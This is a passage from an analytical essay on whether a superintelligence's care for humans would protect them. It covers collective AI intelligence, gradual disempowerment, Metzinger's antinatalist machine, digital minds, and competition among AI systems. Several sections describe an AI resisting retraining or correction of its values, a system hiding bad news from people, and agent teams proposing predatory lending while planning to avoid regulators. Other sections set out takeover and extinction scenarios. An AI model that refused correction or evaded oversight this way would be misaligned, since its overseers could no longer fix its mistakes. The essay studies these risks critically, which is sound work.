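Competition could also give an AI that cares about humans a reason to weaken that care deliberately. It might accept caring somewhat less if that gave it a much better chance of beating a rival that would kill everyone. But humans would gain nothing from its victory if it stopped caring about them entirely in order to win.

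Hinton says only that "most" caring AIs would keep the instinct. He expects those that do to protect people, and BetaKit quotes him as saying "it's only those AIs that are going to protect us from rogue AIs". That would work if the caring systems were stronger or arrived first, as Sutskever also hopes. If a careless or hostile system got ahead, the others might still care about humans but be unable to protect them.

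### Keeping the wrong kind of care

The table's last column shows the problem with Hinton's argument. An agent protects the care it has, whether or not its makers intended it. The AI that gives humans 1% would therefore reject a redesign that made it give 10%, for the same reason that the other AI would reject a cut.

Training a system to care about the wrong thing may be worse than giving it the wrong amount of compassion. Suppose feedback has taught a system to want people to *look* contented. Developers notice that it hides bad news from people, and try to retrain it to care about how people's lives are really going. The retraining would be a disaster by the system's current standard, because well-informed people frown more. The system would have the same reason to resist as a mother offered a pill that would make her love all children equally. She might agree that the world would be fairer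 if everyone took it, but she would still worry about what would happen to her own child.

A system that cared about the wrong people would resist change just as strongly. If it had learned to care only about its users, it would have no reason to extend that care to anyone else. If it had a mistaken idea of what was good for people, it could keep imposing that idea because it cared about them.

Developers would therefore want the care to be hard to remove but easy to correct. One way to get both might be to make the system unsure whether it had understood human welfare properly. Suppose it thinks there is a probability $q$ that a correction from its developers would be right. If the correction would do $b$ of good if it were right and $d$ of damage if it were wrong, the system should accept it when

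$$qb > (1-q)d$$

If $b$ and $d$ are equal, the AI will accept any correction that seems more likely right than wrong. An AI that knew less about people than its developers did would accept most corrections. But a superintelligence would have good reason to think it usually understood people better than its developers. As the AI grew more capable, $q$ would tend to fall, and the AI could refuse a correction even when the developers were right.

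## How a collective intelligence would treat its human members

Developers mostly train and test AI systems one at a time, but a superintelligence might consist of many systems working together, perhaps with people among them. Few things deliberately harm their own parts, but whether people would be safer inside the group than outside it depends on how the group makes decisions and what it does with members it no longer needs.

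### Three kinds of collective

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, thinks people and computers are forming a "global brain". *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes this as a network of people, linked by communication technology, that solves problems collectively and organises itself without anyone in charge. When thousands of people link to a useful web page, more people find it, much as a path forms where people walk. The network stays fairly responsive to people as long as they do most of the reading, writing and choosing.

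In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen compares the change he expects from the internet to the evolution of animals from single cells. He calls it a metasystem transition, a term he takes from the physicist Valentin Turchin. In such a transition, separate things become parts of a larger system that controls how they interact, so the whole gains power over its parts. People can leave a website that treats them badly, but if the comparison holds, they might be unable to leave the larger system, just as a liver cell can't leave the body.

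In a society of many AI systems, the systems would decide how to treat humans by trading, voting or threatening one another. David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British programme on AI safety, thinks coalitions of aligned AIs could lead to safety. Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he has lowered his estimate of the chance of doom to 5%. Such a society would stay responsive to people only while the systems that cared about them kept enough power.

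Competition might wear that power down. Suppose that caring systems start with 90% of the resources but grow more slowly than the others by a fraction $s$, because they spend something on people. The careless systems catch up after doubling $n$ times, where

$$n = \frac{\log_2 9}{s} \approx \frac{3.17}{s}$$

If caring about humans slows growth by a tenth, careless systems would need about 32 doublings to increase their size ninefold relative to caring ones. If it slows growth by a hundredth, they would need 317, and they would run out of atoms in the observable universe long before then. So steady competition wouldn't eliminate care that used few resources, though a race decided by a few days' lead still might.

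In companies and governments increasingly run by AI, people would still officially make the decisions, because they would own the shares and win the elections. In practice, much of the power might lie with the AI systems that write the plans busy ministers sign. Companies and governments have had to respond to people partly because they couldn't operate without them.

### Cells in a body

A body feeds its cells, keeps them warm and defends them against infection, so it may seem a reassuring model for how a collective intelligence would treat its human members. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski, Levin and colleagues, 2022) describes one way that cells come to act together. Neighbouring cells can connect through channels called gap junctions, which carry signals directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. If an injury makes calcium surge in one cell, the calcium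 spreads to its neighbours with nothing to mark which cell was injured. A cell that harms its neighbour soon suffers the same effects. On this account, the cells are still selfish, but the self they look after now includes their neighbours. Cells that lose these connections can become cancerous and treat the rest of the body as mere surroundings.

But healthy bodies also kill their own cells. An adult has about 30 trillion human cells and replaces roughly 330 billion every day, or about 1%. Many of these cells take themselves apart when they receive the right signal. An embryo's fingers separate because the cells between them die. The thymus, an organ that prepares immune cells, kills most of the cells it produces because they wouldn't work or might attack the body.

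If a larger mind replaced its human members at the same rate, nearly 90 million people would die every day, compared with about 170,000 now. The population could still stay at eight billion, and the larger mind could be perfectly healthy.

Some cells last a lifetime, including most neurons in the brain, which the body can't easily replace. Comparing people in a larger mind to cells in a body therefore suggests that people would be safe if they were hard to replace. A useful worker has the same kind of protection, and it would disappear once a machine could do the same job.

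Cells also have a genetic stake in the body that people wouldn't have in a machine. Nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes, so a skin cell that dies for the body helps copies of its genes reach the next generation. As far as anyone knows, a skin cell has no experiences or plans, so it loses nothing that would matter to it by dying.

Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, may be a closer parallel to humans inside a larger mind. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. They have since multiplied enormously, but they have lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone. Mammalian red blood cells discard their mitochondria as they mature. If humans followed the same path, they would survive as a species but would not govern themselves, and some parts of the larger mind would remove them.

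Engineers might try to connect people and machines with something like gap junctions, the channels that pass signals directly between cells, so that the machines registered human pain as damage to themselves. This would protect people better than their usefulness alone, but only while the connection stayed open. The machines might block it before harming people, as surgeons numb a leg before amputating it.

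### Kind members and an unkind whole

A collective might treat people badly even if all its members cared about them. Suppose a bank employs four kind people. An analyst finds out which customers bring in the most money. A loan designer offers lower monthly payments to anyone struggling. A lawyer checks that every loan's terms are clear and legal. A salesman tells every eligible customer about the lower payments, so that nobody misses out.

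A woman borrows $3,000 from the bank for 18 months at 2.5% a month. Her monthly payment is $209, and if she keeps to that schedule she will pay $762 in interest. After six months, the bank offers to spread what she still owes over a new period of 18 months, which cuts her payment to $149. She accepts gratefully, and accepts a similar offer every six months after that. Five years after taking out the loan, she has paid about $1,350 in interest and still owes about $100. The analyst notices that customers like her are unusually profitable, so the bank looks for more of them.

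Each employee followed a rule that a decent person could defend, and nobody lied to the customer or wished her harm. But nobody's job included working out how much she would pay in total.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in teams of AI agents. In one test, a bank asked a simulated consultancy how to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, because it recognised this as predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. The team also planned how to minimise scrutiny from regulators.

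On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Teams did better on business and worse on ethics in all 12 tasks. Ten were consultancy problems that Shen and colleagues based on real enforcement actions by US agencies, and the other two were software projects.

Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did those jobs without considering the larger problem. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations, so their concern for the customers had little effect on what the team proposed.

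The gap isn't inevitable. It was much smaller on the consultancy tasks when the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Other companies' models also showed a smaller gap, though they scored lower on ethics to begin with. Whether the team had a hierarchy made little difference.

A collective can also be kinder than its members. Many people who would never give money to a stranger pay taxes that support strangers, and vote to keep doing so. So we can't use tests of individual AI systems, whether the results are good or bad, to infer how a group of them would treat people.

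### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI trying to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought to function. AI could remove that need, which would also make it harder for people to steer these systems.

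In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. If AI did the work, less of the money would reach people, and companies would have less reason to make things for them. A company that insisted on human managers might lose to one that let AI make faster decisions. People might also stop learning skills they expected AI to acquire, which would leave them less able to compete even before AI had those skills.

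States have depended on people for taxes and for soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on human work. A policy that made people 10% less productive would cut its revenue by 8%. If only 5% came from human work and the rest from AI companies, the same policy would cut revenue by only 0.5%. The government might then neglect schools and hospitals with little effect on its budget.

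Culture has had a similar safeguard because ideas have needed people to spread them. An ideology that destroyed its believers would eventually die out. AI systems that wrote for one another could keep such an ideology going without human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example of ideas spreading through machines in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality with little prompting. But journalists and internet users did much of the spreading, so this is weak evidence that a culture could continue without people.

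Fixing one system could weaken another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for food and rent, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. The companies would also have more money to spend on influencing the government.

People might end up rich but with little say in what happened, or AI-run companies might outbid them for land, energy and food. Either could begin while AI still needed a few thousand technicians. Either could also happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning the systems one at a time wouldn't be enough.

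### Whether people would stop it

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it. That could make it hard for people to decide when to object. But in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička thinks they would object, and criticises Kulveit and colleagues for imagining a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

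Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and even a sound bank may fail. People who expected AI to make them powerless might likewise strike or revolt long before AI could do so. Jedlička calls a break in society caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruptions could come from these reactions as well as from advanced AI itself.

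He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies and governments would have strong reasons to resist, and growing power to do so. But his point about timing is good. Opposition would be most effective early, while employers still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers. It could also backfire, since a government that feared a revolt might automate its police sooner.

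Another reply is that institutions can outlast the reasons people had for creating them. Norway discovered a huge oil field in 1969 and is still a democracy. Rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again. These cases show that people don't lose their rights as soon as they stop being useful. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. Pensioners can vote, and today's workers expect to draw pensions themselves.

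AI systems might also help people keep control by warning them that they were losing it, but a warning wouldn't remove the incentive to automate. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have one owner, that an owner gains $1 million by handing management to AI, and that with each handover, each of the 1,000 owners loses $2,000 worth of influence over the economy. An owner who automates gains a net $998,000 from that decision, whatever the others do. If they all automate, each gains $1 million and loses $2 million. An honest AI adviser would tell every owner this, and each would still do better by automating. The advice would help only if the owners could also make and enforce an agreement.

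### Care as a measure of intelligence

Doctor and colleagues offer a more hopeful account, in which intelligence and care grow together. They define stress as the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be. Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the ability to find ways to relieve it. They compare agents by the largest goals each can pursue across space and time, a limit they call the agent's "cognitive light cone". A bacterium manages the sugar around it. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, while a person can work for things that will happen after she dies.

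An agent that tried to relieve everyone's stress would have the largest light cone of all. Buddhism offers a model for such an agent in the Bodhisattva, who vows to seek complete knowledge to help every sentient being, which requires understanding an endless variety of needs. Doctor and colleagues propose this vow as a design principle for AI.

But "care" in this sense covers anything an agent works to change, so a machine that wanted to turn distant galaxies into paperclips would have a far larger light cone than any human. Doctor and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that even a wish to possess or destroy everything is narrow, because it serves only one agent's limited desires. They also consider Māra, a Buddhist devil who wants to keep every being from awakening. Māra attends to everyone, as a Bodhisattva does, but they argue that his goal requires less intelligence because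 he only wants things to stay as they are.

This doesn't help with the paperclip maker, which would want to change nearly everything. Its goal is easy to state, as is curing every disease, but achieving either could require enormous knowledge. The argument makes it plausible that caring well for everyone would take great intelligence, but it doesn't show that a highly intelligent system would have to care about anyone.

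Doctor and colleagues also suggest that an agent could come to care about others if the sensors that monitor its own condition began to monitor theirs. The information would also have to make the agent want to relieve their distress, since a poker player can notice her opponent's distress and use it to take his money. Gap junctions have roughly this effect on cells, because the signal of a neighbor's injury arrives as if the injury were the cell's own, but engineers would have to build or train the motivation into a machine.

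### Alignment through membership

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, works on this problem at Softmax, a research company he started with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. He told Core Memory that the same general principles govern the alignment of ants in a colony, people on a team and cells in a body.

Softmax's *Align to flourish* contrasts two ways of aligning AI. Most companies try to make AI systems obey a person or a set of rules. That works until the person or the rules are wrong, and a more intelligent system will more often know better than whoever is in charge. In what Softmax calls organic alignment, the members of a group depend on one another and come to share the goal of making the whole group flourish. They do different jobs for the group, like liver and muscle cells in a body, and keep adjusting to each other. Softmax expects intelligence to help,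 because smarter members would be better at working out how to fit in.

This is a reasonable criticism of alignment by obedience, and it addresses the kind of failure in which some agents ignored their colleagues' concerns. But a group can flourish by removing a member. Shear has compared failures of organic alignment to cancer, in which a part turns against the whole. Humans would have at least as much to fear from a group that worked well and had decided it was better off without them.

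The order of Softmax's plan makes this more worrying, because people would be joining a group that had learned to flourish without them. Softmax wants to begin with small groups of AI agents in simple simulated worlds, combine them into larger and more capable groups, and bring people in once the agents are advanced enough.

The evidence so far comes from games. In Cogs vs Clips, AI agents have to survive and produce goods together on an asteroid, and Softmax plans to include human participants in later tests. Agents that play well together might only have learned that teamwork raises their score. Experimenters could test whether they have learned more than this by adding a weak agent that uses supplies and can never contribute. If the others kept it alive even when doing so lowered the group's score, that would be some evidence that membership can protect people who are no longer useful.

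## Objections to relying on compassion for survival

Humans might be unwise to rely on a superintelligence's compassion, even if it did care about them. A compassionate superintelligence could conclude that humans would be better off not existing, or that others needed their resources more. It could protect humans so thoroughly that they no longer ran their own lives. It could also lose to rivals that cared about nobody.

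### Compassion that favours ending lives

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that is entirely on humanity's side. It respects people's interests and the values they gave it, and they accept that it reasons about ethics better than they do. After studying how human minds work, it decides that humanity should end.

In Metzinger's scenario, the machine discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise, and that for almost all of them, the bad in life outweighs the good. It also notices that people think helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier, and infers that they value reducing suffering above increasing happiness, whether or not they know it. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if no more people were born. Metzinger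 says people can't accept this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to stay alive.

Metzinger presents this scenario as a possibility to consider, not a prediction. Antinatalists generally want people to stop having children and don't want to kill anyone, so everyone now alive could live out their lives, and humanity would be gone in little more than a century. But he expects people to declare war on the machine immediately. It would then have to give up or use force, and their objections might not persuade it to stop if it attributed them to bias.

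Metzinger also denies that there are moral truths, so denying them doesn't rebut his argument. His machine is only trying to make people's existing values consistent. The premise about suffering is easier to attack, and he concedes that it might be false, or that people could make it false. In his Scenario 2, the machine helps people redesign their brains so that their lives become worth living. A superintelligence that could do this would have much less reason to prevent births. Wild animals would still suffer, though, and Greenblatt would count a drastic enough redesign without consent as death.

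Existence bias may well be real, since creatures that clung to life however bad they felt would have left more descendants. The bias would make people's wish to go on living poor evidence that their lives are good, but it wouldn't show that their lives are bad. The machine would need another way to measure how well a life was going, and Metzinger leaves open what that would be.

The conclusion also depends on how much more suffering matters than happiness. Suppose a life contains $h$ units of happiness and $s$ units of suffering, and each unit of suffering counts $w$ times as much. The life is worth starting if

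$$h > ws$$

If a life contains 60 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and suffering is multiplied by a weight $w$, the happiness outweighs the suffering as long as $w$ is less than 2. If suffering took absolute priority, a single toothache would mean that eighty otherwise happy years were not worth starting. Most people who think relieving pain is more urgent than adding happiness would reject that conclusion, so their intuition alone can't justify the machine's decision.

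Gloor argues in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* that the result depends on what the machine's makers meant by ethics. The machine would never conclude that wanting to live was a bias if they told it to infer people's values from their choices, but it might if they told it to work out what better-informed and more consistent people would want. Gloor also thinks that experiences aren't all that matters in a life, because people have goals that give it meaning. For example, a novelist may willingly go through years of frustration to finish a book.

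He considers requiring the machine to persuade people, by honest argument alone, that it has understood their values. Developers could let a machine argue for antinatalism but forbid it to act without people's agreement. This would protect people by respecting their choices, not by making the machine more compassionate.

### Beings with stronger claims

An impartial AI might want people to live but conclude that other beings would benefit more from the resources people need to survive. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is far better than any human at turning resources into wellbeing. They think digital minds, which run on computers, could be super-beneficiaries. Such minds wouldn't need housing or medicine, and engineers could free them from the boredom that makes human pleasures fade.

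In one example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 for a month. At this rate, the energy that supports a city of a million people could support 120 million digital minds. If an AI cared equally about every mind and couldn't provide for them all, it would have a strong reason to let the city starve.

Rejecting utilitarianism wouldn't remove the problem, as Shulman and Bostrom show with the example of a universal basic income. Suppose a government pays each of eight billion people $20,000 a year, and digital minds have an equal right to the payment. Once there were 792 billion digital minds, the same budget would provide only $200 each. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but a person would starve on it. Software can be copied quickly, and eight billion digital minds would reach 792 billion in fewer than seven doublings. Digital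 minds would then also have 99% of the votes.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the original paper combines two different claims, that a single digital mind could get more out of resources than a person could and that digital minds could greatly outnumber people. Limits on copying would help with the numbers but not with each mind's stronger claim to resources.

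Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this would be about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. For ordinary people, it might be over 90% as good as keeping everything, because the total would be so large. If AI could reach 10²¹ stars, the human share would be more than ten million stars for each person now alive.

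An AI that was certain that only total welfare mattered would still refuse, since even 0.01% could support a vast number of digital minds. But a little doubt could change its decision. Suppose it gives probability $u$ to the view that humans have a special claim, and scores the best outcome on each view as 1. Compared with giving digital minds everything, the compromise loses 0.0001 on the utilitarian view and gains 0.9 on the other. It is worth accepting if

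$$0.9u > 0.0001(1-u)$$

which is true if $u$ is more than about 1 in 9,000. This assumes that the scores on the two views are comparable. Shulman and Bostrom note that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would still recommend giving everything to super-beneficiaries.

They think such an arrangement would be hard to maintain. They suggest, among other things, making sure that most digital minds want to uphold it, though they ask whether it is wrong to engineer someone's preferences to get their consent. They also defend limits on copying, arguing that societies would probably limit reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Either measure would be much easier to introduce before digital minds became a majority.

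Animals also have claims on an AI's compassion. People kill about ten land animals a year for every person alive, so an AI that cared about chickens as much as people might see humanity mainly as a danger to animals. But it could protect chickens without harming anyone, for example by supplying meat grown from cells. Concern for wild animals might even help people, because an AI that wanted forests and reefs to flourish would have to keep Earth warm and lit. That concern would instead harm people if the AI decided, as Metzinger's hypothetical AI does, that most animals' lives are bad.

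### Kindness without freedom

In Jack Williamson's science-fiction story *With Folded Hands* (1947) and his novel *The Humanoids* (1949), robots exist to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They keep people safe and do every job better than people can, but they forbid anything dangerous and use drugs or brain surgery on anyone who remains unhappy. They obey only orders they consider safe, so nobody can order them to leave.

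The robots seem to have too narrow an idea of what is good for humans, and a wiser machine might let people climb mountains. But they still wouldn't be free according to Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master may do whatever he likes, but only as long as the master allows it. People under a benevolent superintelligence would be in the same position, as were Hume's weak creatures, who could keep possessions only with permission.

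Some people would accept this. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* distinguishes a world in which people receive less than 1% of income but live well from one in which AIs keep them poor and oppressed. The commenter considers the first "OK", and many people would surely prefer it to extinction. On Pettit's account, the first world would still be wrong because people couldn't stop it from turning into the second.

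This objection is to the machine's power rather than its compassion. An indifferent superintelligence that nobody could resist would dominate people just as completely. A compassionate one would at least have a reason to use its power well, and if it cared about people's freedom, it could give up some of that power, for example by supporting independent AI systems strong enough to stop it from overruling people. People would still depend on these systems, but no single one could act unchecked.

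People might also lose the ability to use whatever freedom they had. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, warns that very helpful AI could leave people too weak to manage without it. He mentions a 2021 survey in which two-thirds of respondents couldn't spell "separate". This is weak evidence, since people may have spelled it just as badly before spellcheckers, and a country can govern itself without good spelling. But if its people no longer understood their laws or power stations, they would have to take the AI's word for how both should work.

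### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks's main argument is that even if some developers build AI systems that care about people, systems that don't care will outcompete those that do. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems would meet these conditions if companies customised them for different purposes, based new systems on old ones, and copied whichever did best.

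Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions. He compares an agent told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law is advantageous. He also argues that the usual reasons animals help one another wouldn't protect people. AI systems would eventually gain little from people's help and would have much more in common with one another than with people. A group that included people might also make worse decisions than one made up entirely of AIs, just as a jury would make worse decisions if toddlers were added to it.

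Steady competition would hardly affect care that used few resources, but it could select much faster against systems that refuse to deceive customers or break the law. If this refusal let careless systems spread 1% faster than caring ones in each generation, then even if caring systems started with a lead of 1,000 to 1, there would be $1.01^{1000}/1000 \approx 21$ careless systems for each caring one after 1,000 generations. Hendrycks thinks several AI generations could pass within minutes.

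Selection can continue after growth ends, because systems can keep replacing one another. Much therefore depends on whether a caring system can keep what it has. If it can, faster rivals can take only what nobody owns yet.

Selection also requires AI systems to differ in how much they care about humans. Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because specialists are useful, but they could differ in ability while sharing the same goals, just as an army's soldiers and nurses have different skills but serve the same country. AI systems could also check copies of those goals for errors much more strictly than cells check copies of their genes.

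War between AI systems, which is Christiano's main worry, could override compassion faster than gradual selection would. The systems could agree in advance to leave Earth alone, but this would work only if each could see whether the others were keeping the agreement, and if the rest were strong enough together to defeat one that broke it. Hendrycks is more hopeful about such arrangements, in which cooperators band together against exploiters, than about kinship or the exchange of favours.

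The surest way to protect an AI's compassion from competition would be a single dominant system with no rivals. Hendrycks tells a deliberately optimistic story in which one company discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to discourage others from building their own. Its researchers are all trustworthy, and nearly every AI reflects their good intentions. He considers this highly improbable. Even if it happened, the outcome would depend on one kind of system. If its compassion turned out to be like that of Williamson's robots or Metzinger's machine, the mistake would be harder to correct because no other AI would be strong enough to stop it.

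### Respect as well as kindness

In his ten-essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should treat one another. He thinks discussions of AI risk too often assume that people and paperclip makers are the same sort of agent, each wanting to fill the universe with its favourite thing. In the sixth essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, he points out that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would be dangerous in much the same way as a paperclip maker.

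His idea of niceness includes giving some weight to what others want just because they want it. If aliens don't want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them. It also includes respecting boundaries, such as those around people's bodies, homes and property. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors.

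Carlsmith then supposes that the sect becomes the most powerful group on Earth through honest work, and eventually uses most of the universe for paperclips while everyone else lives safely on what they own. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing everyone and taking their things, and he thinks it wouldn't justify the same violence in response.

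An AI that respected people in this way would be less dangerous than one that was only compassionate. If it thought their lives were bad, it could tell them so and let them decide. It wouldn't take their land just because digital minds could use it better, and it wouldn't stop them from swimming because they might drown.

But respect for boundaries has exceptions, such as the rule that nobody may torture a child even in their own home, and Carlsmith agrees that preventing serious harm can justify crossing a boundary. He discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky asks the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer run by very slow aliens who have something like factory farms. Humans would be the slow aliens to a superintelligence, which might generally respect their boundaries but still shut down their factory farms.

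A limit on killing could also fail if the stakes were high enough. Many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five but might accept doing so to save a million. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with a threshold like this could still kill everyone, because the number of lives it could create elsewhere might exceed any threshold its makers had in mind.

He doesn't think respect for boundaries is enough by itself, either. People could lose all their property through legal deals. Love, joy and even consciousness could also disappear without anyone breaking a rule. Preventing that would require agents who cared about these things and had enough power to preserve them.

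Carlsmith doesn't claim that AI systems will be nice. One reader of his series agreed with its direct claims but said there was no workable plan for dealing with superintelligence along these lines. That seems right, because the essays describe an aim for developers without explaining how to train a system to share it. Carlsmith does see a practical use for tolerance while humans and AI systems have roughly comparable power. Giving systems with different values a fair stake in the future might make them more willing to work with people.

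### The four outcomes compared

Compassion and cooperation would protect different things. The table assumes that the superintelligence eventually stops needing or fearing people. In the last column, people bargain with the superintelligence while they still can, and it also cares about them.

| | Compassion alone | Cooperation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Likely while the care lasts, if it is for people now alive | Ends once people are neither useful nor dangerous | Protected twice at first, then only by care |
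| Welfare | Could be very high | Could fall below today's level even while people are useful | Could be very high, with some protection at first if care fails |
| Self-government | Only by permission | Real while people have leverage | Real at first, then by permission |
| Share of the long-term future | Whatever the AI thinks right | Probably very little | Larger if the AI keeps its early promises |

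Bargaining power matters most while people can still switch the AI off, because it gives them time to notice and correct the problem if the AI has learned the wrong kind of care.

Respect for boundaries would protect self-government most. An AI that believed people had a right to run their own affairs would be less likely to stop letting them do so than one that only wanted them to be content. People still wouldn't be free in Pettit's sense, because they couldn't stop the AI if it changed its mind.

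### Successors instead of survival

All these objections assume that humanity ought to survive. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) asks whether our extinction would be so bad. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about AI, thinks humanity's great task is to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it decide the future. He thinks it would have to be conscious, for example, and keep developing new abilities.

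There is a serious argument for this view. Few people think our ape-like ancestors should have prevented humans from evolving to keep the world for themselves. Someone who insists that humans must always be in charge may just be favouring their own group. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on many moral views that value creating good new lives, never creating super-beneficiaries would waste most of the future's potential value.

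But a species can have successors without being killed by them. If people gradually chose to have fewer children and left the world to machines they admired, nobody would have to die early. A takeover that killed eight billion people who wanted to live would wrong them however happy the machines were afterwards. It might also leave no one to benefit from the future, because the machines might feel nothing, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

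Someone who values successors above humans doesn't have to choose between them. Under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, the successors would get 99.99% of everything and humans would survive. People who favor successors would still disagree with others about who should be in charge, but a machine that killed everyone to get the last 0.01% would be hard to call a worthy successor.
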